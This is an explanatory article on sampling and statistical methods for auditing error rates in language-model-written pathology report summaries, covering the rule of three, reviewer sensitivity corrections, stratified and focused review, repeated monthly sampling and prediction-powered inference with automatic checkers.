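If a random sample of 40 summaries contains no serious errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is 7.2%. Such a sample would be good evidence against a rate of 15% or 20%, but it would not rule out serious errors in as many as 576 of the 7,982 summaries.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

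| Summaries reviewed, none with a serious error | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who had done 60 operations without a complication could rule out a complication rate above about 5%, but a 5% rate of cut bile ducts would still be alarming.

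The bound has to be calculated separately for each group of reports, and it is much weaker for small groups. For the five or so breast cancers in a sample of 40, finding no errors would give an upper bound of 45% on the error rate. For a cancer with no summaries in the sample, the audit gives no bound.

### Rare errors need large samples

In *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic’s Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports*, 0.88% of the explanations had a significant error. If Song and colleagues' summaries had serious errors at the same rate, there would be about 70 among the 7,982. A random 40 would contain none of them with this probability:

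(1 − 0.0088)⁴⁰ = 0.70

So seven out of ten audits would find no such error, even with a perfect reviewer. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a team needs to sample 339 summaries, the smallest n for which 0.9912ⁿ is at most 0.05.

A sample of 339 would contain three serious errors on average, enough to show that they happen but too few to measure how often. Even with the full 1,134 explanations, the rate is very uncertain, because the Wilson interval for 10 errors out of 1,134 runs from 0.5% to 1.6%. A hospital that wanted to know whether a new model had halved the rate of serious errors would need a sample of several thousand.

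### When the reviewer misses errors

These calculations assume that the reviewer finds every serious error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining studies of harm from medical treatments, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for events.

If the reviewer finds a share s of the serious errors, the probability that a random summary has a serious error and the reviewer finds it is p × s, which replaces p in the formulas. In the paediatric emergency trial, clinicians corrected 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 27%. If a reviewer of pathology summaries found serious errors at the same rate, this probability would be 0.88% × 27%, or about 0.24%. The last row of the table is only an illustration, because the 27% comes from another kind of document and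 one type of error.

| Share of serious errors the reviewer finds | Chance that a review of 40 summaries finds none | Summaries needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 339 |
| 80% | 75% | 424 |
| 50% | 84% | 678 |
| 27% | 91% | 1,245 |

At one minute per summary, reading the sample in the first row takes less than six hours, and reading the one in the last row takes about 21. The upper bound when reviewers find no errors also rises, because the team has to divide it by the sensitivity, s. With 27% sensitivity, the 7.2% bound becomes 26%, or about 2,100 of the 7,982 summaries.

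A team could respond by having two people read each summary or by having one person read each of twice as many summaries. Suppose it has time for 800 readings and each reviewer finds half of the serious errors. A sample of 800 summaries would contain about seven serious errors, and the reviewers would find three or four. A sample of 400 would contain three or four, and two reviewers working independently would find three quarters of them, or two or three. Reading new summaries therefore finds more errors for the same effort. But double reading gives the team some idea of how much its reviewers miss, so it makes sense to double-read a random part of the sample.

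### Correcting the error rate

Reviewers miss some errors and also flag some summaries that have none, so the share they flag can be too low or too high. A team that has measured how often both mistakes happen can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let θ be the true share of faulty summaries, s the reviewer's sensitivity and c the reviewer's specificity, which is the share of accurate summaries that the reviewer correctly leaves unflagged. The reviewer flags some faulty summaries and some accurate ones, as set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

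share flagged = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (share flagged + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

In an invented audit, a reviewer flags 60 of 500 summaries, or 12%. In a separate test, the same reviewer found 16 of 20 planted errors and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 accurate summaries, so sensitivity (s) is 0.80 and specificity (c) is 0.95. The corrected rate of faulty summaries is (0.12 + c − 1)/(s + c − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%, which is about 47 of the 500. The reviewer would find about 37 of those and wrongly flag about 23 accurate summaries, for a total of 60.

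Here the correction lowers the estimated error rate even though the reviewer misses one error in five, because accurate summaries are so common that false alarms among them outnumber the missed errors. If a second pathologist checks every flag and removes the false alarms, c is close to 1 and the formula becomes approximately the share of summaries with a confirmed flag, divided by s.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks because s and c are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The paper covers grading by a language model, but the calculation is the same for a human grader. In the invented audit, this interval runs from 1.7% to 16.6%. A Wilson interval for the raw 12% would be much narrower, from 9.4% to 15.1%, and wouldn't contain the corrected rate.

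Most of the interval's extra width comes from testing the reviewer on accurate summaries. If the reviewer had wrongly flagged 20 of 400 instead of 5 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 4.9% and 15.7%. Adding planted errors would help much less, because faulty summaries are a small part of the total. A team that only plants errors therefore neglects the larger source of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot test to decide how many examples of each kind to use.

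The correction becomes unreliable when the reviewer is hardly better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), one of several recent papers to apply it to language models, reports that the result becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. With a sensitivity (s) of 27% and a specificity (c) of 80%, that term is 0.07, so a one-percentage-point change in the share flagged moves the estimate by about 14 points.

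Dividing a checker's flag count by its sensitivity can't give a useful estimate of errors when the count is zero, because the result is zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a later batch of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate again failed none because the developers had never connected it to those scores. A hospital that sees no flags from its checker should first find out whether flags are reaching anyone.

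### Does the test match the audit?

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the reviewer is as sensitive and specific in the audit as in the test. The proportion of faulty summaries can differ between the two, because the team measures s and c separately. A team could therefore plant errors in half of its test summaries, although only a few per cent of real ones are faulty. Lee and colleagues show that this gives the method an advantage over alternatives that become biased when that proportion changes.

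Reviewers may be less alert in the audit, where errors are rarer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. Either problem would make s too high and the corrected error rate too low.

The same difficulty arises when the test covers only some of the material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. In a test, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the test included no such pairs. The researchers say it is plausible but untested that the error rates were the same for them. A hospital would be making a similar assumption if it tested a reviewer on breast cancer summaries and applied the result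 to lymphoma summaries.

Adding test cases to an audit doesn't show that the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates in a different set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own correction, which used an audit of 288 items to adjust results for a different set of 300. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on the assumption that the rates were the same in both sets. The safest test for a hospital is to plant errors among the summaries it is auditing, in proportion to the types of report it handles.

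### What more summaries would not fix

A larger random sample reduces the effect of chance, but several other problems remain however many summaries people read.

Reviewers who never look for omissions have zero sensitivity to them. Under the rules that Song and colleagues' student followed, an audit of all 7,982 summaries would not have counted any missing margins. Because the audit covered every summary, the interval around its error rate would have had zero width, and a reader could easily have mistaken the result for a complete account.

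A random sample also represents only the collection it came from. Song and colleagues say that their results are limited to one dataset, which consists of scanned reports. A hospital that used the same model on electronic reports would have fewer scanning errors and might have more trouble with addenda. Similarly, an audit of lung cancer summaries can give very precise results for lung cancer but almost no information about breast cancer summaries.

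Counting errors or sentences instead of summaries can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 40 summaries have 29 sentences each and none of the 1,160 sentences contains a serious error. Applying the rule of three to the sentences gives an upper bound of 0.26% per sentence, but this assumes that sentences are independent. If errors cluster in the same summaries, the team has 40 pieces of evidence rather than 1,160. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by recalculating its results 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random and keeping all the comparisons from each paper together. An auditor could do the same with whole summaries.

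A reviewer's sensitivity for whole summaries also depends on how many errors each summary contains. A reviewer who notices half of all errors will flag half of the summaries that contain one error. If a summary contains three and the reviewer notices each independently, the chance of flagging it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. To correct the estimated share of faulty summaries, a team therefore needs the sensitivity for whole summaries, which can be much higher than the sensitivity for single errors.

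An audit also goes out of date when the model or the prompt changes. The new version may well be better, but the team can't simply add the old reviews to the new ones to get a larger sample.

The harm also depends on what readers do with the summaries. At a rate of 0.88%, 10,000 summaries would include 88 with a serious error. If clinicians open the source report before acting on nine out of ten summaries, and notice the error when they do, they would act on about 9 of the 88 erroneous summaries. If they open it for only one in ten, they would act on about 79. The audit would give the same error rate in both cases, so to estimate harm, a hospital also needs to know how people use the summaries.

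### Random and focused review in pathology laboratories

Pathology laboratories had to choose which cases to check long before language models existed. A second pathologist re-examines some cases and compares the new diagnosis with the original. The College of American Pathologists' updated guideline, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), strongly recommends that laboratories have procedures for such reviews. Error rates in the studies it was based on ranged from 0.1% to 10.0%, depending on the review method and the type of case.

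AHRQ's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* summarizes a 2008 study in which Raab and colleagues compared two ways of choosing cases for review. For five years, pathologists at one institution reviewed randomly selected surgical pathology cases. They then spent a year reviewing consecutive cases in five subspecialties where diagnosis was difficult. A major error was one likely to affect treatment, such as calling a malignant tumour benign.

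| | Random review | Focused review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | Nearly 7,500 | 380 |
| Cases with an error | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Cases with a major error | 27 (0.4%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Cases reviewed for each major error found | About 280 | About 32 |

Focused review found major errors at nearly nine times the rate of random review. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the Wilson intervals are 0.25% to 0.52% for random review and 1.8% to 5.4% for focused review. The two reviews were done at different times, so a change in the reviewers or their habits could account for some of the difference. The errors were in pathologists' own diagnoses, so the percentages don't apply to summaries by a language model. But the reason for the difference, that reviewers find more errors where errors are more common, should apply to summaries too.

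This is also why focused review can't give an overall error rate. The overall rate depends on the cases nobody selected:

overall rate = (share selected × their error rate) + (share not selected × their error rate)

If the difficult cases make up 10% of a laboratory's work and 13.2% of them have an error, they contribute 1.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. That rate is 2.2% if 1% of the other cases have an error, and 5.8% if 5% do. Reviewing additional difficult cases would not help to determine which rate is correct.

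Random review allows an estimate of the number of major errors across all cases. The 7,500 cases were 3.5% of the institution's surgical pathology cases, so there were about 214,000 in total. Applying the interval of 0.25% to 0.52% for the major error rate gives roughly 500 to 1,100 major errors among them. Focused review is better for finding and correcting as many errors as possible before they affect patients.

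A focused review can also start from a wrong guess about where the errors are. Raab and colleagues' reviewers found no major errors in two of the five subspecialties, while 6.0% of cases in the worst subspecialty had one. If the 380 cases were evenly divided, each subspecialty had 76, so finding no major errors would still be consistent with a major error rate of up to 3.9%.

Many pathology departments already review selected types of case, such as abnormal cells in the oesophagus and certain brain tumours, according to The Pathologist's *Driving Down Diagnostic Discrepancies*. A hospital checking summaries might select reports with several specimens, an addendum or an X in the stage, because models have made, or could easily make, mistakes with each of these.

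### Sampling difficult reports more heavily

A team can get many of the benefits of both designs through stratified sampling, which means dividing the summaries into groups before the review, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting the results by group size.

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year, of which 2,000 come from complex reports and 8,000 from simple ones. Reviewers read a random 200 from each group and find errors in 30 of the complex ones (15%) and 4 of the simple ones (2%). Complex reports account for 20% of the total, so the overall rate is:

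0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.6%

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 34 out of 400, or 8.5%, because half of the sample came from complex reports. A simple random sample of 400 would have contained about 18 faulty summaries. The stratified estimate is also slightly more precise, with a margin of about 1.8 percentage points either way, compared with 2.1 for the simple random sample.

The team has to read some summaries from the simple group, even though most of them will be accurate. Otherwise the review is a focused one again, and the team has no error rate to multiply by the simple group's weight of 0.8. The team also needs to record each summary's group, or nobody can apply the weights later.

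### Repeating the sample

A single audit can't detect later changes, so a hospital could review a new random sample each month. The College of American Pathologists similarly advises laboratories to periodically monitor the results of their case reviews and adjust their targets as staff, workload and systems change.

Reviewing 40 summaries a month gives 480 in a year. If none had a serious error and the tool stayed the same, the upper bound would fall from 7.2% to 0.6%. If the supplier had updated the model at the end of November, only December's 40 summaries would apply to the new version, and the upper bound for that version would be 7.2%.

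Monthly samples are better at detecting a sudden deterioration. Suppose 1% of summaries normally have a serious error, reviewers find every one, and the hospital investigates whenever a monthly sample contains three or more. At the normal rate, it would investigate in less than 1% of months. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the chance of an investigation would be 78% in the first month and 95% within two. If the update raised the rate only to 3%, the chance in any one month would be 12%, so the hospital might not notice for most of a year. The hospital could temporarily review more summaries after each known update, when a change is most likely.

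### Adding an automatic checker

Software can check every summary in a collection, but its estimate of the error rate may be biased. Prediction-powered inference corrects this estimate using the small sample that human reviewers can check, because their judgements are usually closer to the truth.

Skipping the human sample can produce misleading estimates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared three approaches on several real tasks, and in every task the interval based on machine predictions alone failed to contain the true value.

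Suppose a hospital has 10,000 summaries. People read a random 400 and find that 20 (5%) are faulty. An automatic checker flags 36 of the same 400 (9%) and 768 of the 9,600 that nobody read (8%). The sample seems to have slightly more than its share of suspicious summaries, so the human figure of 5% is probably a little too high. The method adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (checker's rate in the rest − checker's rate in sample)

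λ (lambda) controls how much weight the checker gets. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%), or 4.5%.

The checker's bias cancels out because it affects both of its rates. If it wrongly flagged an extra 3% of all summaries, its two rates would be 11% and 12%, still one percentage point apart. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the checker is biased, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human sample alone.

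How much the checker helps depends on how well its flags match the human judgements. If it flagged 18 of the 20 faulty summaries and 18 accurate ones, setting λ = 0.5 would make the estimate about as precise as one from 670 human reviews without the checker, compared with the 400 the team has. Setting λ = 1 would not improve precision, because the false alarms would add as much random variation as the correct flags removed. If the flags were unrelated to the real errors, the best λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be about as precise as one from the 400 human reviews alone.

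The same sample can show how many of the summaries the checker passes contain errors. The checker passed 364 of the 400 summaries, and people found errors in 2 of those, or 0.5%. The Wilson interval is 0.2% to 2.0%, so probably between about 13 and 175 of the 8,832 unread summaries that passed contain errors. A team that has people read only the flagged summaries can't calculate this range. Zhang and colleagues could have used the same method on the breathing and coughing summaries that their second model had approved.

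Automated checkers can be much more accurate on some kinds of report than others. For such cases, Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined prediction-powered inference with stratified sampling and obtained substantially narrower confidence intervals. A hospital could give the checker more weight on short biopsy reports, where it agrees closely with pathologists, and have people read more of the long cancer reports.

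All of these estimates depend on the human judgements being correct. If the reviewers overlook half of the omissions in the 400 summaries, the combined estimate will be too low by about half, however good the software is. The hospital would still have to measure its reviewers' sensitivity with planted errors and adjust the estimate to match.
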